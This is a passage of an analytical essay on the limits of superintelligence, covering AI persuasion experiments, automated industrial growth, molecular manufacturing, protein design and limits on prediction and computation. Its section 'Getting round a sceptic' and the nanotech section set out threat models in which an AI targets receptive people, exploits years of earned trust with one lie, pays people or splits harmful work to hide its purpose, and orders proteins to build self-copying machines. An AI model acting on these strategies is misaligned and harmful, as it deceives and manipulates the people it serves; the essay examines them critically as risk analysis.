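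A rough calculation suggests that simply supplying more facts would not make an AI irresistible. In the contest with experts, persuasion rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of claims. Going from 12 to 37 claims, a little over one and a half doublings, came with a gain of about 4 points, or roughly 2.6 per doubling. At that rate, another 10 points would take more than 500 claims in a 14-minute conversation, or one every second or two, which nobody could take in. To do much better, a superintelligence would need another way to persuade people, and experiments on current models can't show whether one exists.

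The most persuasive models also made more false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points on average, and people who disagreed at the start by 26.1. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of about 6 claims and 16% across all the models and settings. The falsehoods seem to be a side effect of producing so many claims, because instructing a model to invent facts made it less accurate but no more persuasive.

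People rarely noticed false claims in the contest with experts, and the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people thought that persuader had lied. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that AI could also talk people into conspiracy theories. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it far less effective, and later corrections undid the persuasion. These results are encouraging as long as the developers control the AI's instructions and someone is available to make the corrections.

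### What a few points can do

A small average shift can decide an election without giving the persuader control over any particular voter. Suppose each voter's support for a proposal is a number from 0 to 100, everyone above 50 votes yes, and the proposal is about to lose 48% to 52%. A persuader then adds five points to everyone's support. Only voters who started between 45 and 50 change their votes. If they make up 4% of voters, the proposal wins 52% to 48%. But a voter who started at 20 is now at 25 and still votes no, and 96% of people vote as they would have anyway.

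The example assumes that the persuader can reach every voter, which is difficult outside a paid experiment. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot with the usual features and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, they instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fit naturally into a conversation. Another group used the ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation at the end in which an AI openly argued against their view.

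Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while one open conversation moved them by 0.49. In an imaginary vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have changed the result by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by about 1, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

The hidden persuasion had little effect partly because it seldom happened. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the subject mentioned. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise it saw more of its arguments but were no more persuaded. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary version and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

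A shift of one point could still decide a very close vote. But even a shift of 21 points, a net change of 21 votes in every hundred, would not give reliable control over a particular person. A plan that depended on one particular opponent changing sides would fail about four times out of five.

Most of the effect also wears off. In the 2025 study of conversations, about 40% of it remained after a month. Five to ten months after the contest with experts, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The increase in donations had also disappeared when the team checked about four and a half months later. However, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a larger shift in moral judgments after two weeks than immediately after the conversation, though only about fifty people took part.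 Fading matters less to a persuader who needs a result on a single day, such as election day, than to one who needs lasting loyalty.

### Mercier's case against gullibility

In his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much harder to fool than most of us think. He reasons that if speakers could easily mislead listeners, listeners would have evolved to stop listening, and human communication would have collapsed. Because it survived, he concludes that people must have defenses against being misled, which he calls "open vigilance". They compare what they hear with what they already believe, and consider whether the arguments are good, whether the speaker knows the subject, and whether the speaker's interests conflict with their own.

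Mercier supports this with a long record of failed mass persuasion. Attempts to brainwash American prisoners in the Korean War won over very few. Nazi propaganda worked mainly where people were already antisemitic. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments and estimated that the average effect of campaign contact on votes in American general elections was about zero.

He accepts that people believe many false things, but he thinks they don't act on most of these beliefs. Many people said they believed that a Washington pizzeria was hiding a child-abuse ring. One man went there with a gun to free the children, while others left bad reviews online. Someone who truly believed that children were locked in a basement would probably do more than leave a bad review.

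The AI experiments support him. Evidence persuaded people better than psychological techniques did, as we would expect if listeners judge arguments on their merits. Quiz takers also followed Claude's advice less often after confidently rejecting one of its wrong answers, 60.5% of the time compared with 72.6% before. They made no such adjustment for human persuaders.

But vigilance has limits. The participants in the contest with experts could judge whether an argument sounded good but not which of its claims were true, and few people could check 37 claims in 14 minutes. Mercier's historical evidence also comes entirely from human persuaders, and defences that evolved against liars of roughly human ability might fail against something far more capable.

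Mercier's partial answer is that when people's more sophisticated defences break down, they become more stubborn, not more gullible, because they fall back on rejecting whatever doesn't fit their existing beliefs. Someone who loses every argument with a machine can still refuse to comply. This stubbornness would protect people from a superintelligence's lies, but it would also make them harder to persuade when it was telling the truth.

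### Getting round a sceptic

Even if Mercier is right about any given person, a superintelligence might not need to persuade a particular person at all.

A superintelligence could try to persuade many people at once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. A human con artist would need months for 300 long conversations, but an AI could run them all in an afternoon. In practice, the attempts would not be independent, because someone might report the first suspicious message and put everyone else on guard. Trying many people therefore works best when the request looks harmless or the targets don't talk to one another.

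It could also choose receptive targets. Individual quiz takers paired with Claude followed its advice on between 10% and 100% of questions. Some of that spread is luck, since each person answered only ten questions, and the weak results for personalisation suggest it is hard to predict who will respond to which argument. But an AI that needed help from one of a thousand engineers could look for someone who was already angry with the company or agreed with the AI's aims. Voss's bank robbers were receptive too, since they probably had good reasons to surrender anyway. Mercier's theory allows for this, because the target doesn't have to change their mind very much.

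A long relationship might be more powerful than either. The human persuaders in the contest with experts were strangers to the people they talked to, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages from friends can be unusually effective. According to Mercier, people use a speaker's record to decide how far to trust them. A system that had given someone excellent advice on health and money for years would have earned a great deal of trust, which it could exploit with a single lie when it mattered most. Open vigilance would offer little protection against that lie, because the person would be judging the system by a perfect record.

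There is not much evidence yet about how such a relationship would develop. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked a language model for advice every day for five days, and personalised models changed how people sought advice and shared information. The voters in the hidden-persuasion experiment trusted their chatbot slightly more after four weeks, but its arguments still had little effect on them. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides data from people who discussed the same subject with an AI over four weeks, which could help show whether the effects of repeated persuasion accumulate. None of these experiments tested the most important case, because none lasted for years or used companion chatbots, which people turn to for friendship or romance.

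Finally, a superintelligence could pay people. Velez and colleagues offered thousands of voters money to have regular conversations with a new chatbot, so they didn't have to convince them that the conversations were a good idea. A courier will deliver a sealed package for the usual fee without having an opinion about what is inside. An AI with money could get a lot done through ordinary jobs like this, most of which would give no one a reason to be suspicious. If a job was obviously harmful, the AI would have to find someone willing to do it for the money anyway, or hide its purpose by dividing the work among several people.

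## Could it produce resources and technologies beyond present knowledge?

An AI with money can hire people to make anything they already know how to make. Some writers expect a superintelligence to go much further and produce wealth by means that nobody today could name. That expectation combines three claims:

- It could produce far more than people do now with methods they already have, such as solar panels and steelworks.
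- It could invent new technologies that obey the known laws of physics, as aircraft did before anyone had built one.
- It could exploit laws of physics that nobody has discovered.

Economists can assess the first claim using records of what industries buy and make. Scientists can partly check the second with simulations and experiments, because they know the laws a design has to obey. They have no comparable way to check the third.

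### Robots that build robots

A factory can make machines but not the workers to run them, so a shortage of people limits how fast an economy can grow. If AI could do every job, robots could build factories that made more robots, and output would compound. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar called this an "industrial explosion" in a 2025 essay for Forethought. It could happen even if the machines became no more intelligent.

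Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast industry could grow. He assumes AI that can do human work at a competitive cost, but no other new technology and no superintelligence. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour would then earn back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of working day and night.

His main evidence is a set of US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. Economists have used such tables since the 1930s, when Wassily Leontief developed the method. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output.

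A simplified example shows why growth could be so fast. Suppose an economy has $300 of buildings and machines, which produce $100 of goods a year and lose 5% of their value to wear. If people consume $80 of the goods, $15 of the remaining $20 replaces what wore out, and only $5 adds to the stock of buildings and machines. The stock grows by 1.7% a year and takes about 42 years to double. If robots do all the work and people consume nothing, $85 adds to the stock, which doubles in less than three years.

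To double in one year, this economy would have to get the same output from only about $95 of capital. Much of a real economy's capital consists of houses, shops and offices, which robots don't need, and this makes such a reduction more plausible. Using the real tables, Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. If people took half the output for themselves, output would double every 20 months. For comparison, Hanson's *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* puts the current doubling time of the world economy at about fifteen years.

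Growth would start more slowly because the robots and automated factories don't exist yet. In Binder's model, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. Prices of physical goods would rise at first as investors competed for machinery and builders, and factories might even employ more people for a while.

Some tasks might be hard to automate, but Binder thinks this would limit production less than one might expect. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. He also expects regulation to slow the explosion without stopping it, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbours.

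The calculation depends on its first assumption, that AI can do all human work. Binder himself thinks current systems are not close to this, and he has failed to automate his own job. His tables also describe an economy in which most industries grow slowly. They list what a mine buys, but not how long it takes to find the ore, gain local support and dig the shaft when every other industry is expanding too. The one-year figure is therefore more useful as evidence that known technology permits very fast growth than as a forecast.

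In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss much faster growth, with doubling times of a week. They describe three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then runs machines that copy themselves, and finally manufactures things with atomic precision. The last phase depends on technology that nobody has, so it falls under the second claim.

### The energy budget

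Known physics leaves a great deal of room for growth. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts, a tiny fraction of what the Sun supplies:

| | Watts | Multiple of present use | Doublings from present use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's energy use | 2 × 10¹³ | 1 | 0 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 8,500 | 13 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 19 trillion | 44 |

If energy use doubled every year, it would take 13 years to match all the sunlight reaching Earth and 44 years to match the Sun's whole output. If it doubled every week, it would take three months to match the sunlight reaching Earth, so growth at that speed could not last long on Earth.

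Solar panels covering 1% of the world's land and converting 20% of the light into electricity would produce about 5 × 10¹³ watts, more than twice what humanity uses. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If energy use also rose tenfold, the panels would need about 4% of the land, roughly a third of the area of the world's cropland.

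Waste heat would limit the use of energy sources other than sunlight to less than the total power of the sunlight reaching Earth. If fusion reactors produced 1% as much power as that sunlight, or 85 times present energy use, nearly all of it would end up as heat. This would add about 3.3 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, which is about the same warming effect as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar panels mostly avoid this problem because they use light that would have warmed the ground anyway.

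Much larger growth would have to happen in space. In 1960, the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with collectors. A sphere around the Sun at the Earth's distance has an area of about 2.8 × 10²³ square metres. Covering it with collectors that weighed ten grams per square metre, an eighth as much as office paper, would take material equal to about 4% of the Moon's mass. The solar system has enough energy and material for this, but nobody knows how to engineer it.

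Raw materials look like a smaller obstacle than energy. Mining makes up only about 1% of output in Binder's calculation, so even a large rise in its costs would hardly slow growth. Cheap oil, however, would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, and replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

A superintelligence could therefore make the world enormously richer without discovering any new law of nature. The result might amaze people, but an engineer could understand what the machines in any of the factories were doing.

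### Smalley's fingers

The best-known proposal for a new technology within known physics is molecular manufacturing. Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random. In the 1980s, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed machines, called assemblers, that would hold reactive molecules in precise positions and build objects from them piece by piece. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a version that might fit on a desk. It would use electricity and a simple fuel such as propane to make large diamond-like products with every atom in its planned position. A nanofactory could also build another nanofactory, so the number of nanofactories could grow exponentially.

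The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, thought assemblers were physically impossible. According to C&EN's *Drexler Smalley Debate*, an exchange in a chemistry magazine in 2003, he had two main objections. The "fat fingers" problem is that the machine's fingers would not all fit where they were needed. A chemical reaction involves several atoms in a space about a billionth of a metre wide, and the machine would need a finger for each atom, with the fingers themselves made of atoms. The "sticky fingers" problem is that an atom would bond to the finger holding it and could not be released. Smalley concluded that assemblers would need "magic fingers".

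Drexler replied in an open letter, available on the Foresight Institute's website, that his machines did not need such fingers. He pointed to enzymes, which speed up reactions in living cells, and ribosomes, which follow genetic instructions to build proteins. Neither grips atoms one by one. A ribosome brings two large molecules together in the right position, where they react with each other.

This is a strong reply to the claim that programmable assembly is impossible, since every living cell does it. The Kurzweil Library's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly*, which takes Drexler's side, reads Smalley's answer as a concession that tools like enzymes could do precise chemistry. But Smalley then argued that such tools work only in water, which would limit what they could make. Drexler wrote in 2004 that he had found no scientist willing to endorse this argument, according to the Foresight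 Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*.

Even if Smalley was wrong about water, ribosomes don't show that a machine can assemble diamond, which is much stiffer than the proteins they make and has a dense network of bonds. Only an experiment could show whether that is possible.

### Ten months with a diamond

*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) traces the history of a few people's attempt to build tiny machines from diamond-like material. Its pseudonymous author, a computational physicist, wanted to check Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI uses such machines to kill everyone. The Nanofactory Collaboration, which began in the early 2000s under the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, hoped to master the basic technique and use it for mass assembly by 2023, and to sell nanofactories by 2030.

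Nearly all the work was theoretical. One typical paper simulated a tool that carries a pair of carbon atoms, bonds them to a diamond surface, and then pulls away. Bonding the atoms to the surface is easy because it releases energy. Releasing them from the tool is harder because they are bonded to it too, and pulling the tool away took less energy if the carbon came with it. In the simulation, a tool with a germanium tip failed to leave the atoms behind four times out of five, and one with a silicon tip failed every time. The tools would also have ruined one another if they touched. A later paper reported that a more advanced simulation of the germanium tool worked every time, which titotal finds hard to believe.

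Only one experimental team joined the project. Its leader, Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, had published a detailed criticism of the idea in 2004 but thought it was worth testing. After ten months, his team had only a few blurred images of a diamond surface, and it needed clear ones to tell whether an atom had landed in the right place. The microscope's tip kept losing its shape. On silicon, a researcher can restore the tip by pressing it into the surface, but diamond is too hard for this, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and move it back.

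The team turned to silicon and built a tiny mechanical switch. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without placing a single carbon atom on diamond.

This history is weak evidence that a superintelligence would fail, because only a handful of people with little money tried, and they gave up after a short attempt. In a discussion of the post *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal says the post examines one method Yudkowsky proposed and does not try to refute the danger of AI as a whole. But the history does show the kind of practical problem that stops such projects. The calculations about tool design were useless until someone could keep a microscope tip sharp, a difficulty titotal thinks almost no theorist would have foreseen.

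Other laboratories have come closer to Drexler's vision in simpler settings, though none of the devices they built can copy itself. In 2008, researchers in Japan used a microscope tip to write "Si" on a surface by swapping single atoms. In 2013, David Leigh's group in Manchester built a molecular machine that moved along a track and joined amino acids in a set order, as a ribosome does. It took about twelve hours to make each link, while a bacterial ribosome can make around twenty links a second. David Baker's laboratory in Seattle has designed proteins that assemble themselves into cages, and others that fit together like an axle and a rotor.

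### The route through proteins

In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI starts with proteins rather than diamond. It emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then pays or persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins assemble themselves into a crude first factory, which builds tougher machines that copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air.

Parts of this plan have some support in nature or in the laboratory. Companies make DNA to order, proteins assemble themselves into complicated machines, and some bacteria can double their numbers in twenty minutes. But there is no such support for the middle step, in which protein machines working in water build something that is better than proteins and doesn't need water.

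*grey goo is unlikely* raises further objections to self-copying machines that are supposed to outdo living cells. Factories often melt materials to shape them, but a microscopic machine cannot keep one part much hotter than another, because heat crosses such short distances almost at once. Machines that need a rare element will also soon run short of it, just as a lack of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria.

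AI has made progress on the first step, designing proteins. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described proteins that its general-purpose models had designed by reasoning and writing code. A report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), gives the laboratory results. In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Specialised models then worked out their amino-acid sequences and selected which ones to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, with at least one success for each target. The specialised program RFdiffusion achieved 19% in its original paper, although the two figures come from separate experiments.

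The second experiment was easier because it started from antibodies that already worked. OpenAI's models rewrote parts of them, and about two-thirds of the new versions still bound to their targets.

A success rate of 10.9% is very useful to someone with a laboratory. If each design has an independent 10.9% chance, a batch of twenty has about a 90% chance of containing at least one that works, and a drug developer may need only one. But the rate is far too low for someone who has to succeed at the first attempt. A machine with ten new parts, each with that chance of working, would work about once in four billion tries. For the machine to have an even chance, each part would need a success rate of 93%. Binding to a target is also much simpler than what the parts of a factory would have to do.

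Testing the parts separately greatly improves the odds. With twenty candidates for each of the ten parts, 200 tests would probably turn up a working version of nearly all of them. So Yudkowsky's plan needs either a laboratory or a huge improvement in accuracy. Such an improvement is possible, but simulations alone can't establish it. OpenAI's newest internal model beat RFdiffusion by 43.7% to 27.8% on a computer test of protein design, but OpenAI had already warned in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* that such tests are "often of limited value", because a better score may not mean a better protein.

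### Kelly against the century in a decade

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made this a general objection in a 2008 essay. He used the word "thinkism" for the belief that greater intelligence alone could solve problems such as disease and ageing. He argued that no mind could work out how the body functions just by reading the existing research, because scientists have not yet done the necessary experiments. Those experiments take time, since faster thinking does not make cells divide or people age any faster.

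MacAskill and Moorhouse take nearly the opposite view in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They expect that AI that can replace human researchers could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. Even a century of progress in a decade would require a tenfold speedup, which Thorstad's bottleneck argument rules out if experiments take up more than a tenth of research time and cannot be shortened.

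But greater intelligence might shorten them. Suppose a project needs twenty experiments in a row, each taking three months and followed by three months of thought. The project takes ten years. If the thinking becomes instant, it still takes five years, as Kelly would predict. If better planning also reduces the number of experiments to five, it takes 15 months, an eighth of the original time. And if the researchers can run those five experiments in two batches, it takes six months.

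Kelly's objection is strongest where a test can't be sped up. To learn whether a drug prevents disease for ten years, doctors have to wait ten years, unless they have an early sign that has been shown to predict the outcome reliably. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, adds that biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and that each gives only part of the answer. The objection is weakest where a computer can do the test, as in mathematics.

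The best evidence on this comes from a survey of 637 American and British scientists. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that would let them do the same work about 1.2 times as fast. However, Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output.

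About 41% of the scientists said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. The survey recruited people through online panels, so it may include too many enthusiasts. Kelly would expect this pattern, but it doesn't refute MacAskill and Moorhouse, because a longer list of hypotheses is an advantage if AI can identify which ones are worth testing.

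So far, AI isn't very good at judging research ideas. In the largest study of its kind, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that AI had derived from their own papers. AI models' ratings of the same ideas agreed only weakly with the scientists'. A small model did much better after training on the scientists' ratings, so the skill may be learnable. But the scientists tended to prefer ideas that resembled their own, and a high rating doesn't show that an idea is true.

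Scientists also use AI mainly for tasks that were never the slowest part of their work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed the messages of 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of their scientific use of it. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

Automated laboratories would help more, but James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that they can be prohibitively expensive and mostly handle some kinds of chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. An industrial explosion could speed up research by making robots and laboratories cheap, so that scientists could test a thousand hypotheses at once instead of the ten they test now. Chan and colleagues list atom-by-atom manufacturing among the possible benefits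 of an intelligence explosion, but they allow that even superhuman AI may not speed up technology much, because it takes time to run experiments, obtain specialised materials and meet regulatory requirements.

For now, a century of progress in a decade looks more plausible in software and mathematics than in medicine. The physical sciences fall somewhere in between, depending on how many of their experiments computers can replace.

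### Physics that nobody has discovered

A superintelligence could go beyond all this if it discovered and used new laws of nature. Physicists know their theories are incomplete. They can't yet combine gravity with quantum theory, and they don't know what dark matter is, although there seems to be about five times as much of it as ordinary matter.

New theories usually leave the old ones intact where people have tested them. Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's, but engineers still design bridges with Newton's equations because the two theories agree almost perfectly at that scale. The physicist Sean Carroll argues that the laws governing everyday matter are already known in this sense. If an unknown particle interacted strongly with ordinary atoms, physicists should have produced it by smashing ordinary particles together. Any undiscovered particle must interact very weakly, decay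 very quickly, or need more energy to create than existing machines can supply, any of which would make it hard to use.

Within those limits, a discovery could still be very valuable. By Einstein's formula E = mc², humanity's entire energy use for a year is equivalent to about seven tonnes of matter. Nobody can turn ordinary rock completely into energy, because its protons appear to be stable, and no experiment has detected one decaying. Under some proposed theories, protons do decay, but very rarely. If one of these theories were right and there were a practical way to speed up the decay, a few truckloads of rock could power the world for a year without violating conservation of energy.

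Other discoveries might be less useful than they sound. Astronomers estimate from the motions of stars that about half a kilogram of dark matter is inside the Earth at any moment, and that it passes through in about a minute. A machine that turned all of it into energy would produce roughly 10¹⁵ watts, which is many times what humanity uses but about 1% of the sunlight that already reaches the Earth.

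Nobody can say how likely any such discovery is. The rate at which new physics has led to powerful technology depends on the period counted. Between 1800 and 1940, discoveries about electricity, radio waves and the atomic nucleus transformed industry and war. Since then, physicists have found dozens of new particles, but none has become a source of energy. There is no good reason to treat either period as the better guide to the next century.

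More intelligence might not settle the question quickly either. Physicists already have many theories that go beyond the established ones and fit everything they have observed. To choose between them, they need new observations, which may require detectors or colliders that take decades to build. A superintelligence might design better instruments or notice something in old data that physicists had missed, but someone would still have to build the instruments, and the old data may not contain the answer.

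## What could no amount of intelligence predict or compute?

An intelligence explosion would have to stop somewhere, and Ord lists several ceilings it might reach. The highest is the limit of what intelligence can do. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments, could lose a game from an unfair starting position, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems or other minds. Lower ceilings could come from a shortage of energy and matter, from the kind of chips and learning methods in use, or from gaps in the training data. Progress might also stall before any of these because of flaws in the AI that began it. Ord warns that people sometimes assume an explosion would reach the highest ceiling, and so imagine the resulting AI as omniscient or perfectly rational.

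Some limits on a perfect reasoner are easy to prove. If someone chooses each move in rock-paper-scissors by rolling a die, no opponent can expect to win more than a third of the games. If someone encrypts a message with a random key that is as long as the message and never reused, an interceptor, however intelligent, can learn only the message's length from the encrypted text.

### Twelve bounces

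In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so any forecast based on imperfect measurements eventually becomes useless. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that this limits a superintelligence too, because no measurement is perfect. Better measurements extend the forecast, but not by much. If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend it by about 20 days, the time it takes errors to double ten times. Measurements a million times more accurate extend it by about 40 days.

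Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, considers a ball bouncing between three round disks, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm apart. If the ball arrives slightly to one side of its expected path, it hits the curved surface at a slightly different angle. The bounce doubles the difference in angle, and the error widens as the ball crosses to the next disk. Here, the error grows at least fivefold per bounce. An error the width of an atom grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, and by then the ball might miss a disk.

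Quantum mechanics allows better than atomic precision for something as heavy as a pinball, although Heninger says it doesn't. Gravitational-wave detectors already register movements far smaller than an atom in 40-kilogram mirrors. For an 80-gram ball, the uncertainty principle would allow precision roughly ten million times better than atomic, but that would make only ten more bounces predictable.

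Chaotic systems are still predictable in some ways. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson concede that a superintelligence might find patterns of this kind that people have missed, though in some chaotic systems even the averages change unpredictably.

They also suggest that chaos in the brain could make people harder to manipulate. Single neurons can behave chaotically, but nobody knows how much this affects a person's behaviour. A manipulator may not need to predict behaviour in such detail anyway, just as a con artist can succeed without knowing what the victim will say next.

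### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Meteorologists have long thought that nobody could forecast the weather day by day more than about two weeks ahead. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this figure to a 1966 study in which errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued for a deeper limit on forecasts, because errors in small features, such as gusts, grow faster than errors in large ones, such as storms, and then spread to the larger scales. Suppose correcting the errors in large features adds eight days to a forecast, correcting those in smaller features adds four more, the next scale down adds two, and so on. The total never passes 16 days, however fine the measurements. If this "butterfly effect" is strong, a thousandfold improvement in measurement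 would extend forecasts by much less than 20 days.

Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model. They ran forecasts from 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. They then compared each forecast with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting data slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The adjusted data cut the average error at ten days by 86%. With more precise arithmetic on 61 of the starting times, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and were measurably better than the ordinary ones for 33 days.

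The weakness of this test is that the team already knew the weather it was trying to match. Small changes grow in a chaotic model, so adjusting the starting data can also steer the model towards a known result. The adjustments may therefore have compensated for GraphCast's own faults instead of correcting the record of the atmosphere. The adjusted starting data reduced the error at four days by 62% in GraphCast, but by 21% in Pangu-Weather, another AI model.

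In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting data alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, which improved the forecasts about as much as changing the data had. They also tried keeping changes to the starting data only when these improved both models' forecasts. The gap between the two models' gains then shrank from 64% to 10%, so some of the corrections may describe the real atmosphere.

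AI weather models may also be a poor guide to the limit of forecasting because they lack the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny errors. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast processes. They compared versions of the AI model Pangu-Weather. When the model forecast in 24-hour steps, small errors grew slowly and forecasts were useful for 9.3 days. When it used one-hour steps, small errors grew much faster, as in physics-based models, and forecasts were useful for only two days. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found that four newer AI models also struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of tiny errors.

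Vonich and Hakim reply that their forecasts matched real weather, not another run of the same model. They add that small errors may affect large weather patterns less than Lorenz thought. This is possible, so the two-week limit is less certain than it seemed. But nobody has made a useful day-by-day forecast 30 days ahead without knowing the outcome.

### One star's worth of energy

Extra computing power also helps little when a problem gets exponentially harder. Suppose a computer has to find a 256-bit encryption key by trying all roughly 10⁷⁷ possibilities. Under Landauer's principle, a law of physics, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If the computer erased only one bit for each key and used the Sun's whole output, the search would take about 3 × 10²² years.

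Ord points out that the Sun is only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars. If all of them were as bright as the Sun and powered the same search, the search would still take about 140 billion years, ten times the age of the universe. Adding 38 bits to the key would cancel the gain from the other stars. Reaching them would also be slow, because nothing travels faster than light. The volume a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, so reaching eight times the volume takes at least twice as long.

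Other kinds of computer could avoid some of these limits. In principle, a reversible computer need not erase bits. A quantum computer could find the key in about 10³⁸ steps, but it would have to do most of them one after another, which would take about 10²² years at a billion steps a second. Splitting the search among a hundred quantum computers would make it only ten times as fast.

Today's hardware is far from these limits. For each multiplication, a leading AI chip uses over a hundred million times Landauer's minimum energy for erasing one bit, although a multiplication involves many bits. Ord notes that even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and that the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of a given chip. An intelligence explosion could therefore level off at the limits of silicon or neural networks, at least until something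 replaced them.

The key-search figures also apply only if there is no better method than trying keys. A method that exploited the cipher's structure might need far fewer steps, and physics cannot show whether one exists.

### Proved limits and believed ones

Mathematicians have proved that some algorithms are impossible. In 1936, Turing showed that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, a programmer could write a second program that ran the predictor on the second program's code and then did the opposite of what was predicted, running for ever if it was predicted to stop and stopping otherwise. The prediction would then be wrong. The proof applies to a superintelligence running on a computer, but it rules out only a method that works for every program. A superintelligence might still give the right answer for most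 programs that people care about.

Many other supposed limits are guesses based on a long failure to find anything better. In about 1960, the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that multiplying two n-digit numbers requires about n² steps, as the method taught in school does. Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, found a faster method within a week. Experts later settled on n × log n as the likely minimum, and in 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found an algorithm that reached it.

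In October 2026, as Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse*, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that take very slightly fewer than n × log n steps. One multiplies whole numbers and another computes the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Harvey wrote that month that experts had widely believed n × log n was the best possible bound for multiplication.

Seven weeks later, OpenAI proved a limit on how much faster the Fourier transform can get. According to Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...*, the fastest possible algorithm in the standard model of such calculations needs about n × √(log n) operations for n data points. For a million data points, log n is about 20 and its square root about 4.5. Leaving constant factors aside, this algorithm is therefore only about 4.5 times as fast as the old one, which was believed to be optimal.

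On the same day, OpenAI released two results about linear programming, which finds the best plan under fixed constraints, such as the cheapest diet that meets someone's nutritional needs. The possible plans form a many-sided solid, and a best one lies at a corner. The traditional simplex method moves along the edges from corner to corner. OpenAI showed that even the shortest route to a best corner is sometimes extremely long, so no rule for choosing the route, however clever, can always make this method fast.

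The other result was a different algorithm that is always efficient and whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts calls these the two big open problems in optimisation. Together they show that a problem can be solvable even when one method for solving it has a proved limit.

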